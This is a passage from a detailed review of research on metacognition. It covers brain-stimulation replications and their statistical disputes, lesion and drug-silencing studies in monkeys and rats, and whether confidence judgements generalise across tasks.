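The researchers made several changes that they considered improvements. They replaced sham stimulation with real pulses to the vertex. Pulses over the DLPFC can hurt and make the face twitch, so volunteers in the original study could probably tell which session was real and may have responded accordingly. The researchers also asked for confidence instead of visibility, with the options "random" and "some confidence", so that volunteers didn't have to keep a running count of their ratings. Finally, they fixed a bug that made the contrast jump at the hardest levels.

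Their most consequential decision was to exclude volunteers whose hit or false-alarm rates, either for the shapes or for their own answers, were below 5% or above 95%. When a rate is near 0 or 1, a single trial can change its z value a lot. Suppose a volunteer makes 75 errors in 300 trials. Calling 30 of these errors "sure" instead of 29 changes z by about 0.04, but calling two "sure" instead of one changes it by 0.28. A person who almost never says "sure" after an error can therefore get a very high or very low meta-d′ by luck.

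This rule removed 27 of the 90 volunteers. Another three were excluded for low accuracy and seven because the stimulation had gone wrong, which left 53, with 12 in the DLPFC group and 12 in the vertex group. Meta-d′ minus d′ changed by almost the same amount in these two groups, with a difference of 0.06 in favour of the DLPFC group (P = 0.41). Rounis and colleagues had found a difference of 0.4 in the other direction. Neither the parietal group nor the one-sided groups showed an effect.

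With so few people per group, this is weak evidence that there is no effect. Bor and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 0.46, which means the data fit no effect about twice as well as they fit an effect of the size that Rounis found. By convention, a value below 0.33 counts as substantial evidence for no effect.

For the second experiment, the researchers therefore returned to a design in which each person served as their own control. Twenty-seven volunteers received DLPFC stimulation on the first day. If their meta-d′ minus d′ changed by more than 0.4 in either direction, they came back for vertex stimulation, and those who changed little after vertex stimulation returned to repeat the cycle. After ten exclusions, 17 people remained. Three got worse at judging their answers after DLPFC stimulation, four got better and ten changed little. Six of the seven who had changed also changed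 by at least 0.4 after vertex stimulation, which should have had no effect. The only person who qualified for a third day got better after both DLPFC sessions.

So nobody showed the full pattern, but the measure is also noisy in one person. Changes of 0.4, the average effect in the original study, were common after control stimulation. Group averages are more informative. After DLPFC stimulation, the average change in the 17 people was +0.07, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.22 to +0.35, estimated from the spread of their scores. A fall as large as the −0.35 Rounis reported is therefore unlikely, but a fall half that size is possible.

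### The dispute over the excluded volunteers

Bor and colleagues then put the nine volunteers with extreme values, four from the DLPFC group and five from the vertex group, back into the analysis of the first experiment. The DLPFC group now did worse than the vertex group (P = 0.037 on a test that counts only changes in the predicted direction). They presented this as an example of how unreliable data can produce a false result. The difference came more from an unexpected improvement in the vertex group (+0.45) than from a decline in the DLPFC group (−0.29).

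They then applied their rule to the original experiment, using summary data from Rounis and colleagues. Thirteen of the 20 volunteers would have failed it in at least one block of trials. This proportion is higher than in the replication, but each volunteer in the original did four blocks instead of two, so had more chances to fail. If failures in different blocks were independent, the rates per block would be about 23% in the original and 16% in the replication.

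Ruby, Maniscalco and Peters (2018), in *On a ‘failed’ attempt to manipulate visual metacognition with transcranial magnetic stimulation*, defended the original study, which Maniscalco had co-written. They simulated two populations of volunteers with the same d′ and biases as in Rounis's data. Stimulation added noise to the confidence judgement after the decision in one population and had no effect in the other. They ran 1,000 simulated experiments on each population for every design, with and without the exclusion rule.

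| Simulated design | Detects a real effect, nobody excluded | Detects a real effect, rule applied | False positives, nobody excluded | False positives, rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment, 20 people | 31% | 43% | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Replication, experiment 1 (35 people in two groups) | 30% | 41% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Replication, experiment 2 (27 people, up to four days) | 37% | 31% | 12.1% | 8.1% |
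| The original's design with 27 people | 39% | 57% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In the designs of the original study and experiment 1, the false positive rate stays near the expected 5% whether or not the researcher excludes anyone. Ruby and colleagues conclude that Bor's exclusions were unnecessary for avoiding false positives. The simulations show that every design except the last, which neither group had used, was more likely to miss a real effect than to find it. The elaborate second experiment was less likely to detect a real effect than a simple repeat of the original with the same number of people would have been.

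They also make the bolder claim that Bor's data support the original finding. In 8.9% of the simulated experiments with a real effect, the result was significant with everyone included but not after exclusions, as in Bor's first experiment. This happened in only 2.9% of those without a real effect. The pattern is therefore about three times as likely if the effect is real, so someone who initially gave the effect a 50% chance should now give it 75%.

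In *Response to Ruby et al*, Bor, Barrett and colleagues (2018) object that false positives were never the main reason for the exclusions. They excluded people because meta-d′ no longer measures self-judgement at extreme values, and such values shouldn't enter the analysis even if the statistics come out fine. They also note that the simulated volunteers follow the standard signal detection model and use parameters from Rounis's data, so the simulations may not describe their own volunteers well.

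Their strongest argument concerns the significant result itself. With the extreme values restored, the scores were not normally distributed, and a rank-based test, which doesn't require a normal distribution, gave P = 0.19. Two other ways of estimating meta-d′ from the same data gave P = 0.66 and 0.65. None of these analyses gave a significant result even with everyone included, so the pattern behind Ruby's figure of 75% did not occur.

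Ruby and colleagues applied the rule to the original data at Bor's request, but put the analysis in the supplement because they considered it unjustified. Seven people remained, and the effect was no longer significant. The loss of significance shows little with so few people, but it is still awkward for their defence, because in their own simulations the rule made the original design better at detecting a real effect without noticeably increasing false positives.

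However, the failed replication is weaker evidence against the effect than its title suggests. In the simulations, an experiment like Bor's first one finds no effect 59% of the time when the effect is real and 95% of the time when it isn't. Someone who thought the effect had a 50% chance of being real should therefore lower that only to about 38% after such a null result. The true effect may also be smaller than the one Rounis reported, in which case these experiments had even less chance of finding it.

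Ruby and colleagues show that the replication was too weak to refute the original and that excluding participants did not protect it from false positives. Bor and colleagues show that the effect depends on how meta-d′ is estimated and how a few people with unreliable scores are handled. Both sides accept that both experiments had low statistical power. Bor and colleagues propose a better experiment that would use brain scans to guide the coil, a rating scale with many steps, a large sample, and both sham and real control stimulation.

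### Pulses during the decision

Rahnev, Nee and colleagues (2016) found that theta-burst stimulation improved self-judgement. They used a longer train over the right DLPFC, at a point further forward than Rounis's, and over the anterior prefrontal cortex. Bor's group already knew about this experiment and saw it as a reason to doubt Rounis's original study, while Ruby's group thought it suggested that different parts of the DLPFC have different functions.

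In *Distinguishing the Roles of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition*, Shekhar and Rahnev (2018) tried to separate the roles of the two regions by stimulating them during the decision. They reasoned that volunteers may adjust their ratings to compensate for 20 minutes of altered brain activity, and that short blocks of stimulation give them less time to do so. Shekhar's (2021) thesis, *Distinguishing the Role of Dorsolateral and Anterior PFC in Visual Metacognition*, describes the same experiment in more detail.

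Twenty-one people took part, and the analysis included 18. They judged whether a faint striped patch tilted left or right and rated their confidence from one to four with the same key press. On every trial the coil gave three pulses, 250, 350 and 450 milliseconds after the patch appeared. The researchers chose these times because recordings in monkeys and a pilot test suggested that people work out their confidence in roughly this window. They used brain scans to aim the coil at the right DLPFC, the right anterior prefrontal cortex or a control site in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch.

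DLPFC pulses lowered average confidence by 0.09 points compared with the control site (P = 0.005) but did not change the M-ratio. In the report's terms, they changed metacognitive bias but not sensitivity. Accuracy and reaction time were the same for all three sites. Unlike Rounis and Bor, Shekhar and Rahnev kept the contrast fixed after an initial staircase, so a loss of perceptual ability could have shown up as lower accuracy.

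The M-ratio did not differ between the three sites overall (P = 0.74). The researchers then split each block of 40 trials in half, in case the effect took time to build up. With pulses to the anterior prefrontal cortex, the M-ratio rose by 0.22 from the first half to the second, while it fell slightly with pulses to the other sites. The rise was significantly larger than the change at either of the other sites (P = 0.028 and 0.012). The result is fragile because the researchers looked for it after the overall comparison had shown no difference, and each half contained only 120 trials per person and site, too few for a reliable M-ratio.

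To explain the results, Shekhar and Rahnev proposed that the DLPFC reads out how strong the visual evidence is and passes this to the anterior prefrontal cortex, which combines it with other information, such as a person's recent ratings or how attentive they feel. In their model, the evidence for the decision is a number x. The confidence judgement uses a copy of x with random noise added, and the farther this copy is from zero, the higher the rating. Stimulating the DLPFC shrinks the copy towards zero, so confidence falls. Stimulating the anterior region reduces the noise, which would happen if the region normally mixes in information that has little to do with accuracy.

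The model reproduces the data, but the researchers chose its settings to do that. To produce the rise in the M-ratio, they had to reduce the noise in the second half of a block from 0.75 to 0.10, whereas the simulated DLPFC effect needed a shift of only 0.072. Three weak pulses per trial seem unlikely to remove nearly all of the random error in people's confidence. The model is better understood as an illustration of how the two regions could differ than as a measurement of what the pulses did.

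### Faces and illusory shapes

Lapate, Samaha and colleagues (2020), in *Perceptual metacognition of human faces*, returned to theta-burst stimulation before the task. They used brain scans to target a part of the left DLPFC close to where Rounis's pulses probably landed on that side. They also stimulated the volunteers' somatosensory cortex. The volunteers then saw happy or fearful faces for 17 milliseconds at six levels of contrast. In one task they said whether the face was upright or upside down, and in another whether it was happy or fearful. After each answer they rated on a four-point scale how clearly they had seen the face.

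Twenty-eight people gave usable data on orientation. At the contrast where each was closest to 75% correct, stimulation of the DLPFC lowered the type 2 AUC (P = 0.027) and meta-d′ (P = 0.046), while d′ stayed the same. Meta-d′ minus d′, which corrects for performance, also fell, but not significantly (P = 0.094). Ratings after errors went up, so people overestimated how clearly they had seen. In Rounis's volunteers, ratings after correct answers went down instead.

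Lapate and colleagues found no effect in the 32 people with usable data on emotion. They are cautious about this difference between the two tasks, because comparing the tasks directly gave a significant result for only one of their measures. Each person also saw only 24 faces at each contrast in each condition, so at 75% correct they made about six errors. Six errors allow only a rough estimate of how well ratings separate errors from correct answers, and averaging over 28 people only partly makes up for this.

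Martin, Lane and Hsu (2023), working in Taipei, repeated the original experiment more closely in *DLPFC-PPC-cTBS Effects on Metacognitive Awareness*. They kept Rounis's shapes and visibility ratings and stimulated each person at three sites, a week apart: the DLPFC, the posterior parietal cortex and the somatosensory cortex, each on both sides. They registered their methods in advance, located the sites with brain scans, and added a task with Kanizsa figures, in which discs with a wedge cut out create the illusion of a square or diamond.

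The DLPFC pulses did not affect the ratings or metacognitive efficiency for real shapes. For illusory shapes, they lowered metacognitive efficiency, while parietal pulses did not. Martin and colleagues suggest that the DLPFC helps form expectations, which matter more when the eyes supply little information, as with an illusory outline. This is plausible, but one can find a similar explanation for almost any difference between two tasks.

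The null result for real shapes is in one respect more informative than Bor's, because this experiment addressed several of Ruby's objections. The researchers compared each participant with themselves, asked for visibility ratings and used the same instructions as the original study. However, they excluded 12 of the 33 people who completed the experiment for poor performance or unstable data, and the pandemic and limited funding had also kept the sample below the planned size. It is unclear whether 21 people are enough. Lapate and colleagues had calculated from the published effect that 19 would give an 80% chance of detecting it, but Ruby's simulations put the chance at 57% even with 27 people and the exclusion rule.

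### Other sites and other judgements

Other researchers compared two patterns of theta-burst stimulation over the anterior medial prefrontal cortex, on the inner surface near the front of the brain, with sham stimulation. Continuous stimulation, which is thought to suppress the cortex, raised metacognitive efficiency, but intermittent stimulation, which is thought to excite it, did not. After continuous stimulation, people gave lower visibility ratings when they were wrong but identified the stimuli about as well as before. Ryals and colleagues (2016) had also improved self-judgement by stimulating the anterior prefrontal cortex.

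These experiments all concern judgements of an answer the person has just given. Miyamoto, Trudel and colleagues (2021), in *Identification and disruption of a neural mechanism for accumulating prospective metacognitive information*, studied judgements made before the task. Volunteers chose between two clouds of moving dots, then said which way the dots in the chosen cloud were moving. In one cloud the direction was unclear, but a correct answer always earned a reward. In the other it was obvious, but the reward came only with a probability indicated by the number of dots. If the easy cloud was rewarded 60% of the time, it made sense to choose the difficult one only if the volunteer expected to judge it correctly more than 60% of the time. The dots changed direction by 90 degrees between the choice and the task, so nobody could work out the answer early.

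Twenty-three volunteers generally chose sensibly. In brain scans, activity in the outer part of the anterior prefrontal cortex predicted how they judged their own chances. When the researchers disrupted this region with magnetic stimulation, people took on decisions they were likely to get wrong. This is the opposite of the improvement in confidence ratings after stimulation of the anterior prefrontal cortex. The result also doesn't fit neatly with Fleming and Dolan's proposal that predictions may depend on the medial prefrontal cortex.

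Confidence also draws on evidence from outside the prefrontal cortex. In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence*, researchers stimulated the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements, just before or after volunteers responded to a visual task. Volunteers' M-ratio was lower when the pulses conflicted with their response than when the pulses matched it. How sure people feel about what they saw may therefore depend partly on the movement they use to report it.

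### Which effects hold up

The table lists the effects by site.

| Experiment | Stimulation | Effect on self-judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Rounis and colleagues | Both DLPFCs, before the task | Less accurate |
| Bor and colleagues, experiments 1 and 2 | Both DLPFCs, before the task | No effect after exclusions |
| Shekhar and Rahnev | Right DLPFC, during the decision | Lower confidence, same M-ratio |
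| Lapate and colleagues | Left DLPFC, before the task | Less accurate for the orientation of faces, no effect for emotion |
| Martin and colleagues | Both DLPFCs, before the task | No effect for real shapes, less accurate for illusory ones |
| Rahnev, Nee and colleagues | Front part of the right DLPFC, and anterior prefrontal cortex, before the task | More accurate |
| Shekhar and Rahnev | Right anterior prefrontal cortex, during the decision | No overall effect, M-ratio rose within blocks |
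| Anterior medial experiment | Anterior medial prefrontal cortex | More accurate after continuous stimulation |
| Miyamoto and colleagues | Outer anterior prefrontal cortex | Worse choices of which task to attempt |
| Premotor experiments | Dorsal premotor cortex, just before or after the response | Less accurate when pulses conflicted with the response |

Stimulating the main part of the DLPFC made confidence or visibility ratings less accurate in some experiments and had no effect in others. The only average improvement was a small, uncertain one in Bor's data. *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* reports results in monkeys that fit this pattern. Stimulation further forward tended to make ratings more accurate. Lapate and colleagues suggest that the effects differ between sites because the sites belong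 to different networks, with the part of the DLPFC that they and Rounis stimulated more strongly connected to the visual cortex than the sites Rahnev's group stimulated.

Researchers arrived at that explanation after seeing the results, and chance could produce a similar mixture. Each experiment had several measures, sites or tasks, and most of the positive findings were just below the conventional threshold of P = 0.05 on some measures and above it on others. If journals are also more likely to publish positive findings, one would expect a few weak effects in each direction even if the stimulation did very little.

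The direction of the effect also conflicts with the evidence from patients. Damage to the anterior prefrontal cortex made confidence ratings less accurate in Fleming's patients, but temporary suppression of the same region made them more accurate in volunteers. One possible reason is that a lesion destroys connections that a few weak pulses leave intact. Another is that theta-burst stimulation doesn't reliably suppress this part of the brain. Bor and colleagues found few other studies in which theta-burst stimulation of the DLPFC had affected thinking, and those effects were patchy. In one, it changed how fast people solved planning problems but not how many mistakes they made. In another, it impaired memory for items two steps back in a sequence but not for items three steps back, which are harder to remember.

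The improvements would be valuable evidence for separability if they proved reliable. If stimulation only made ratings worse, that could just mean that rating is the more fragile ability, but general disruption shouldn't make a fragile ability better. The unchanged performance counts as a dissociation only if the effect on self-judgement is real, because pulses that did nothing would also leave performance unchanged.

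None of these experiments meets all the conditions that Bor and colleagues set out in 2018. The experiments by Shekhar and Rahnev and by Lapate and colleagues used four-point scales and brain scans to guide the coil, but they had 18 and 28 usable participants, respectively, and no sham condition. Martin and colleagues also used brain scans, but they used a two-point scale and had 21 participants.

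## Monkeys and rats that choose well but judge their choices badly

Researchers who stimulate a volunteer's brain through the skull can rarely check which neurons they affected. They have more control with monkeys and rats, because they can remove a chosen piece of cortex and examine the brain afterwards, or inject a drug that silences a small patch and record the drop in activity there. But animals can't say how sure they are, so researchers have to infer their confidence from behaviour.

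### Reading confidence from behaviour

One method lets the animal decline a test. *Working Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex* describes an experiment in which monkeys had to remember a location and later move their eyes to it. On some trials they could decline the memory test before responding. A monkey that mostly declines the tests it would have failed seems to know something about the state of its memory. However, it gives no answer on the trials it declines, so researchers can't calculate an M-ratio.

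Post-decision wagering solves this problem by having the animal answer first and then bet on the answer. Miyamoto, Osada and colleagues (2017), in *Causal neural network of metamemory for retrospection in primates*, trained two monkeys to do this with a joystick. For one monkey, a high bet earned 0.8 millilitres of liquid after a right answer, but nothing and an extra ten-second wait after a wrong one. A low bet earned 0.6 millilitres after a right answer and 0.5 after a wrong one. If the chance of being right is p, the high bet earns 0.8p millilitres on average and the low bet 0.5 + 0.1p. Ignoring the delay, the monkey should bet high when p is above about 0.71. For the other monkey the amounts, in the same order, were 1.1, 0.6 and 0.4 millilitres, so the threshold was 0.44. Guessing gives a 50% chance of being right, so only the delay gave this monkey a reason to bet low. The researchers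 adjusted the amounts during training until each monkey chose both bets about equally often.

A bet has only two levels, but the time an animal will wait for a reward is a graded measure of its confidence. Lak and colleagues (2014) used this measure with rats. The reward came after an unpredictable delay if the rat had chosen correctly, and never came if it had chosen wrongly. The longer a rat waits without a reward, the less likely it is that its choice was right, so a rat that was more confident at the start should wait longer. Because a reward ends the wait, researchers withhold it on some correct trials to measure how long the animal will wait.

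If waiting time reflects confidence, then as the task gets easier, animals should wait longer on correct trials and give up sooner on errors. This follows from the signal detection model. When the stimulus is clear, an error happens only if noise pushes the evidence just past the threshold, so the evidence for the wrong answer is weak. When the stimulus is unclear, noise can push the evidence well past the threshold, so the animal can be fairly sure of a wrong answer.

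With any of these methods, the animal may have learned a rule based on outward cues, such as betting low whenever the two pictures look alike or whenever it was slow to respond. Miyamoto's monkeys took longer over their errors, but their response times did not differ significantly between high and low bets, so they probably were not basing their bets on their own speed. Such a rule also should not transfer easily to a new task, yet monkeys can transfer their use of the escape option, according to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*.

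### Lesions in macaques

*Mnemonic Introspection in Macaques Is Dependent on Superior Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (Kwok, Cai and Buckley, 2019) compared three groups of macaques. Three monkeys had lost the upper part of the DLPFC on both sides. Three others had lost much of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies on the underside of the frontal lobe above the eyes and helps animals judge the value of rewards. Seven had not had surgery. The operated monkeys did the tests an average of 22 months after surgery.

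On each trial a red cross appeared somewhere on a touchscreen and the monkey touched it. The monkey then touched a blue square, and after a delay two identical red crosses appeared. Touching the one in the original position earned a banana-flavoured pellet. In one version, the delay varied from 1 to 16 seconds. In the other, it was always one second, but the distance between the crosses varied from 5 to 23 centimetres.

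These monkeys had no way to bet, so the researchers used response speed as a measure of confidence, since people and animals tend to respond faster when they are surer. They counted the faster half of each monkey's responses as confident and the slower half as unsure, then calculated the M-ratio as usual. To check whether a monkey's speed was related to its accuracy, they randomly shuffled its fast and slow labels many times and recalculated the M-ratio each time. The table shows the percentage of these shuffled M-ratios that each monkey's real M-ratio exceeded, which should be around 50 if speed and accuracy are unrelated.

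| | Delay varied | Distance varied |
|---|---|---|
| No surgery | 99.5, 99.5, 99.5, 99, 99, 99.5, 99.5 | 99, 89, 76.5, 96.5, 83, 75.5 |
| Orbitofrontal lesions | 93, 99.5, 99 | 94, 99, 98 |
| Upper DLPFC lesions | 99, 81, 99.5 | 1, 83, 48 |

When the distance varied, the M-ratio differed between the groups (P = 0.028), and group membership accounted for 55% of the variation between monkeys. The DLPFC monkeys scored lower than the healthy ones (P = 0.034, one-tailed), while the orbitofrontal monkeys did not (P = 0.97). When the delay varied, the groups did not differ. The effect comes mainly from two of the three DLPFC monkeys, since the third scored about as well as half the healthy monkeys. The healthy monkeys' scores were also modest on this version. Only two of the six beat 95% of their shuffled scores, perhaps because each monkey did only about 210 trials.

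It is also doubtful that the lesions left accuracy on the memory task intact. Kwok and colleagues report no impairment because the groups did not differ significantly, but on the version with varied distance the P value was 0.061. This implies that group membership accounted for about 46% of the variation in accuracy, nearly as much as it did for the M-ratio. As in the New York lesion study, the groups were so small that a real loss of accuracy could have gone undetected.

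This version of the task also mixed easy and hard trials, which can inflate the M-ratio, as staircases do in people. When the researchers split fast from slow responses separately at each distance, the groups' M-ratios no longer differed significantly on the standard test (P = 0.091), though they did on a rank-based test (P = 0.027). The simpler phi coefficient still differed significantly on the standard test (P = 0.008).

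### A double dissociation between regions

The orbitofrontal monkeys judged their spatial memory normally, but they did so badly on a rule-learning task that the researchers could not analyse their confidence. The task was modelled on a card-sorting test for people. The monkeys saw a coloured shape and had to pick a match from three others, by colour or by shape, and the rule changed without warning whenever a monkey got 85% right over 20 trials. The DLPFC monkeys did the task normally, and over 3,000 trials each, their M-ratio did not differ from that of healthy monkeys.

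Each lesion therefore impaired one ability and spared the other. This double dissociation between two regions shows that the DLPFC lesions were not simply more damaging in general. But the two abilities it separates are judging one's spatial memory and following a changing rule. A double dissociation between performance and self-judgement would also require monkeys whose spatial memory got worse while their M-ratio stayed normal. Lesions slightly lower in the frontal lobe might produce this pattern, since Kwok and colleagues cite evidence that damage there impairs spatial memory itself.

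### Pulses during the judgement

*Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection* (2022) describes an experiment by some of the same researchers that measured confidence more directly. Monkeys saw two pictures and had to choose the sharper or the blurrier one, depending on the monkey, by placing a hand on it. A correct choice earned water only if the hand stayed there for an unpredictable period of 5.25 to 11.25 seconds, so a monkey could show doubt by lifting its hand early.

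On each trial, each of two monkeys received a single magnetic pulse over right area 46d, part of the DLPFC. In some blocks the pulse came 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared, while the monkey was still judging them, and in others it came 100 milliseconds after the choice. As a control, the researchers rotated the coil by 90 degrees, which kept its sound and vibration but directed the field away from the target. Each monkey did about 2,300 trials over 20 days.

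Pulses during the judgement lowered the M-ratio in both monkeys (P = 0.002 and 0.013), while pulses after the choice had no effect (P = 0.77 and 0.41). Accuracy, reaction time and average waiting time stayed about the same. After the control treatment, each extra second of waiting went with 16% higher odds that the choice was right in one monkey and 19% higher odds in the other. After real pulses during the judgement, an extra second changed the odds by less than 1% in both. Confidence should also produce longer waits after easy correct choices and shorter waits after easy errors, but this pattern disappeared after those pulses.

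This is a cleaner result than most of those from human volunteers. Real pulses after the choice were a good control because they felt the same to the monkey as the pulses that had an effect. The staircase settled at a similar difficulty with and without stimulation, although in one monkey the difference was close to significant (P = 0.074). Both monkeys showed the effect separately, but there were only two, and each daily M-ratio comes from about 58 trials.

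The results cast some doubt on Kwok's measure of confidence. In the undisturbed monkeys, reaction time predicted accuracy but not how long they waited. So reaction time and willingness to wait do not measure the same thing, and a lesion that changes the link between speed and accuracy may not affect self-judgement. After pulses during the judgement, faster responses went with longer waits, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.20). The researchers suggest that the monkeys used their own speed as a cue after losing better information.

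### Silencing the judgement of particular memories

Miyamoto's monkeys saw four pictures one after another. A few seconds later, they saw a single picture next to a symbol that meant "not seen". They had to choose the picture if it had been among the four, or the symbol if it had not, and then bet on their choice. Brain scans showed that one region around area 9, in the upper DLPFC, was more active before high bets on the first three pictures. Another region, further back in area 6, was more active before high bets on the last picture.

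The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons by activating their inhibitory receptors, into one of these regions on both sides of the brain. They ran nine sessions per region, with about 60 trials before and 60 after each injection. Silencing area 9 made the monkeys' bets on the first three pictures match their accuracy less well, while silencing area 6 did so only for the last picture. The average drop was about 2.1 times its standard deviation across sessions for area 9 and about 1.2 times for area 6. Recognition did not change (P > 0.9), and injections of salt water had no effect.

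This is another double dissociation between regions, but here both sides concern self-judgement. A monkey can lose the ability to judge its older memories but keep it for the newest one, which is evidence against a single faculty. However, the estimates for single sessions are rough. Half of the trials tested a picture from the list, so if the four positions came up equally often, the last picture was tested only seven or eight times before and after each injection.

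In a follow-up, Miyamoto, Setsuie and colleagues (2018) silenced the frontopolar cortex, or area 10, at the front of the brain. This selectively impaired the monkeys' judgements of their own answers about pictures they had not seen. In the earlier scans, the same area had been somewhat more active before high bets on new pictures, but the difference was not significant after correction for testing the whole brain. The New York patients had lost roughly this region, and their ratings of their word memory were normal. But they saw one old and one new word on every trial, so their ratings could not show whether they had trouble with new items in particular.

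### Predicting one's own success

Miyamoto, D'Ambrogio and colleagues (2026), in *Brain activity, disruption and connectivity comparisons identify origins of human metacognition*, tested whether monkeys can judge a decision before making it. Four macaques learned an adapted version of the task in which human volunteers had chosen between a difficult cloud of moving dots and an easy one that was rewarded only sometimes. The monkeys chose the difficult cloud more often when they were more likely to get it right, but this pattern was reliable in all four only when the motion was fairly clear.

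In 80 sessions with three of these monkeys, the researchers disrupted parts of the prefrontal cortex with focused ultrasound or applied a control treatment. Disrupting area 45a, on the lower outer side of the frontal lobe, changed how the monkeys used their own chances of success. Disrupting an area 12.5 millimetres away, on the border with the orbitofrontal cortex, weakened the influence of the other cloud's reward probability instead. Neither disruption affected how well the monkeys then judged the direction of the dots (P = 0.70).

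In the area 45a experiment, the monkeys chose the difficult cloud less often the better their chances were, whereas a monkey with no idea of its chances should ignore them. The researchers suggest that without a reliable estimate, the monkeys came to avoid the difficult cloud on trials where they would normally have chosen it, and stayed indifferent on the rest. The change may therefore have involved a new preference as well as poorer self-judgement.

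### The orbitofrontal cortex in rats

Lak and colleagues trained rats to identify which of two odours was stronger in a mixture, and measured how long they waited for the reward. When the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex, the rats chose as accurately as before, but their waiting times no longer reflected how likely they were to be right. Kwok's monkeys had lost much of the same region but showed no deficit in self-judgement.

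Different measures of confidence could explain the conflict. Reaction time ends when the monkey chooses, and the measure doesn't require the animal to give anything up. A waiting rat has to maintain its confidence for seconds while weighing it against what it gives up by staying. In other experiments, the activity of single neurons in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex during the wait followed the pattern expected of confidence. The region may therefore be necessary for acting on confidence rather than for forming it. Kwok and colleagues favour a similar explanation, and also point out that the rats judged odours while the monkeys judged memories. The monkeys also had almost two years to recover, whereas silencing a region with a drug leaves no time for the rest of the brain to adapt.

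### Neurons that carry both the choice and the confidence

In all these experiments, the researchers disturbed self-judgement and tried to leave choices unaffected. Other experiments suggest that choice and confidence come from the same neurons. Kiani and Shadlen (2009) recorded from the lateral intraparietal area, part of the parietal cortex where activity builds up while a monkey decides which way a cloud of dots is moving. On some trials, after the dots had disappeared, the monkey could decline to answer and take a small but certain reward.

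The monkeys took the certain reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. When they turned it down, they were more accurate than on equally difficult trials without that option, so they were not just reacting to how hard the stimulus looked. The neurons that indicated which direction the monkey would choose also indicated how sure it was. Strong or weak activity came before a choice of direction, and intermediate activity tended to come before the monkey took the certain reward.

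Recordings alone can't show whether an animal relies on the recorded neurons, so Fetsch and colleagues (2014) passed small electric currents into parts of the visual cortex where neighbouring neurons respond to the same direction of motion. The monkeys then chose that direction more often, and they also changed how often they took the guaranteed reward, much as if the dots had moved more strongly in that direction.

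This experiment is weak evidence against separability. The visual cortex supplies the evidence for the decision, so applying current there is like changing the stimulus, which would affect even a completely separate monitor. The result shows that confidence uses the same sensory evidence as the choice. Kiani and Shadlen's finding is stronger evidence because the parietal neurons are closer to the decision, though it shows only a correlation.

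The two sets of results can both be explained if choice and confidence depend on the same evidence but a separate step computes confidence from it. Suppose visual and parietal neurons represent the evidence about motion as a number that is positive for one direction and negative for the other. The number's sign determines the choice, and prefrontal regions convert its distance from zero into a bet or a waiting time. A current that shifts the number would change both choice and confidence, as Fetsch and colleagues found. A pulse that disrupts only the prefrontal step would make the waiting times less informative without changing the choices, as happened in the monkeys with stimulation over area 46d.

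The timing of the pulses' effects is consistent with this arrangement. Pulses to area 46d had an effect while the monkey was looking at the pictures, when the evidence was available, but not after it had chosen. The orbitofrontal cortex, which carries a confidence signal during the wait, could contribute later.

Miyamoto and colleagues found that silencing prefrontal regions affected only their monkeys' bets, whereas Kiani and Shadlen had found choice and confidence in the same parietal neurons. Miyamoto and colleagues considered two explanations. The frontal and parietal cortex may play different roles, or the results may differ because their monkeys judged memories while Kiani and Shadlen's judged moving dots. The experiment on area 46d favours the first explanation, because its monkeys judged pictures in front of them and still lost the link between confidence and accuracy when pulses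 disturbed the prefrontal cortex.

A separate read-out could also be more fragile than the rest of the process. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* notes that giving monkeys another mental task at the same time impairs their confidence judgements but not their accuracy. The extra task produces the same pattern as the pulses and injections, without damaging any particular region. Fragility alone does not easily explain why silencing area 9 affected bets on different pictures than silencing area 6 did, but it could explain much of the evidence from single regions.

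The arrangement also predicts the missing half of a double dissociation. Damage to the shared source should make choices less accurate but leave the M-ratio about the same, because confidence would still use all the remaining evidence. Researchers could test this by silencing the source, rather than shifting its activity in one direction, and measuring the M-ratio from bets or waiting times.

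## Whether good self-judgement carries over from one task to another

The experiments with lesions, pulses and injections mostly test whether self-judgement can fail while performance survives. To find out whether self-judgement is a single faculty, researchers usually compare healthy people's M-ratios on several tasks. The idea comes from intelligence research, which found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common element the general factor, or g.

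Weak correlations between people's M-ratios on different tasks count against a single faculty, but they don't show that self-judgement is separate from performance within each task. If sensing whether a memory is right were simply part of remembering, and sensing whether a perception is right were part of seeing, self-judgement would be inseparable from performance, yet people's M-ratios for memory and vision could still be unrelated. Strong correlations are better evidence for separability. If people's M-ratios correlate across two tasks and their d′ values don't, something other than skill at the tasks must be affecting how informative their ratings are.

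Correlations also depend on differences between people. If everyone had an equally good general faculty, only task-specific differences would remain, and M-ratios would not correlate across tasks even though each person used the same faculty for all of them. Many of the volunteers are healthy university students, who may not differ much in this faculty.

### Sensory tasks and memory tasks

Song and colleagues (2011) gave volunteers a contrast task and an orientation task. People whose confidence ratings were informative on one task tended to give informative ratings on the other, although their perceptual thresholds on the two tasks were unrelated. Other researchers later found that M-ratios correlate across sight, hearing and touch. But Garfinkel and colleagues (2016) found that self-judgement about one's own heartbeat was related to self-judgement about one's own breathing, and that neither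 was related to self-judgement on a touch task.

A 2018 meta-analysis pooled 19 experiments from 12 papers. In the nine experiments that compared one sensory task with another, the average correlation was 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.76). In the ten that compared perception with memory, it was 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.21), not significantly different from zero. This matches the split between dots and words in the New York patients.

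The format of the tasks may explain part of the contrast. In a two-choice memory task, people see two words and pick the one they studied. In a yes/no task, they see one word and say whether they studied it. Ratings are much less informative after "no" answers than after "yes" answers, so two-choice vision and yes/no memory tasks differ in format as well as subject matter. Lee, Ruby and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types*, suggest that this is why McCurdy and colleagues (2013), who used two-choice tasks for both memory and vision, found a correlation between the two, while Baird and colleagues (2013), who mixed the formats, did not. When Lee and colleagues compared two-choice tasks in 100 people, the correlation between short-term memory and vision was 0.31.

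However, the split between perception and memory persists. *Intention offloading* describes an experiment in which M-ratios correlated between two perceptual tasks, but neither correlated with the M-ratio for memory.

### How noise hides a correlation

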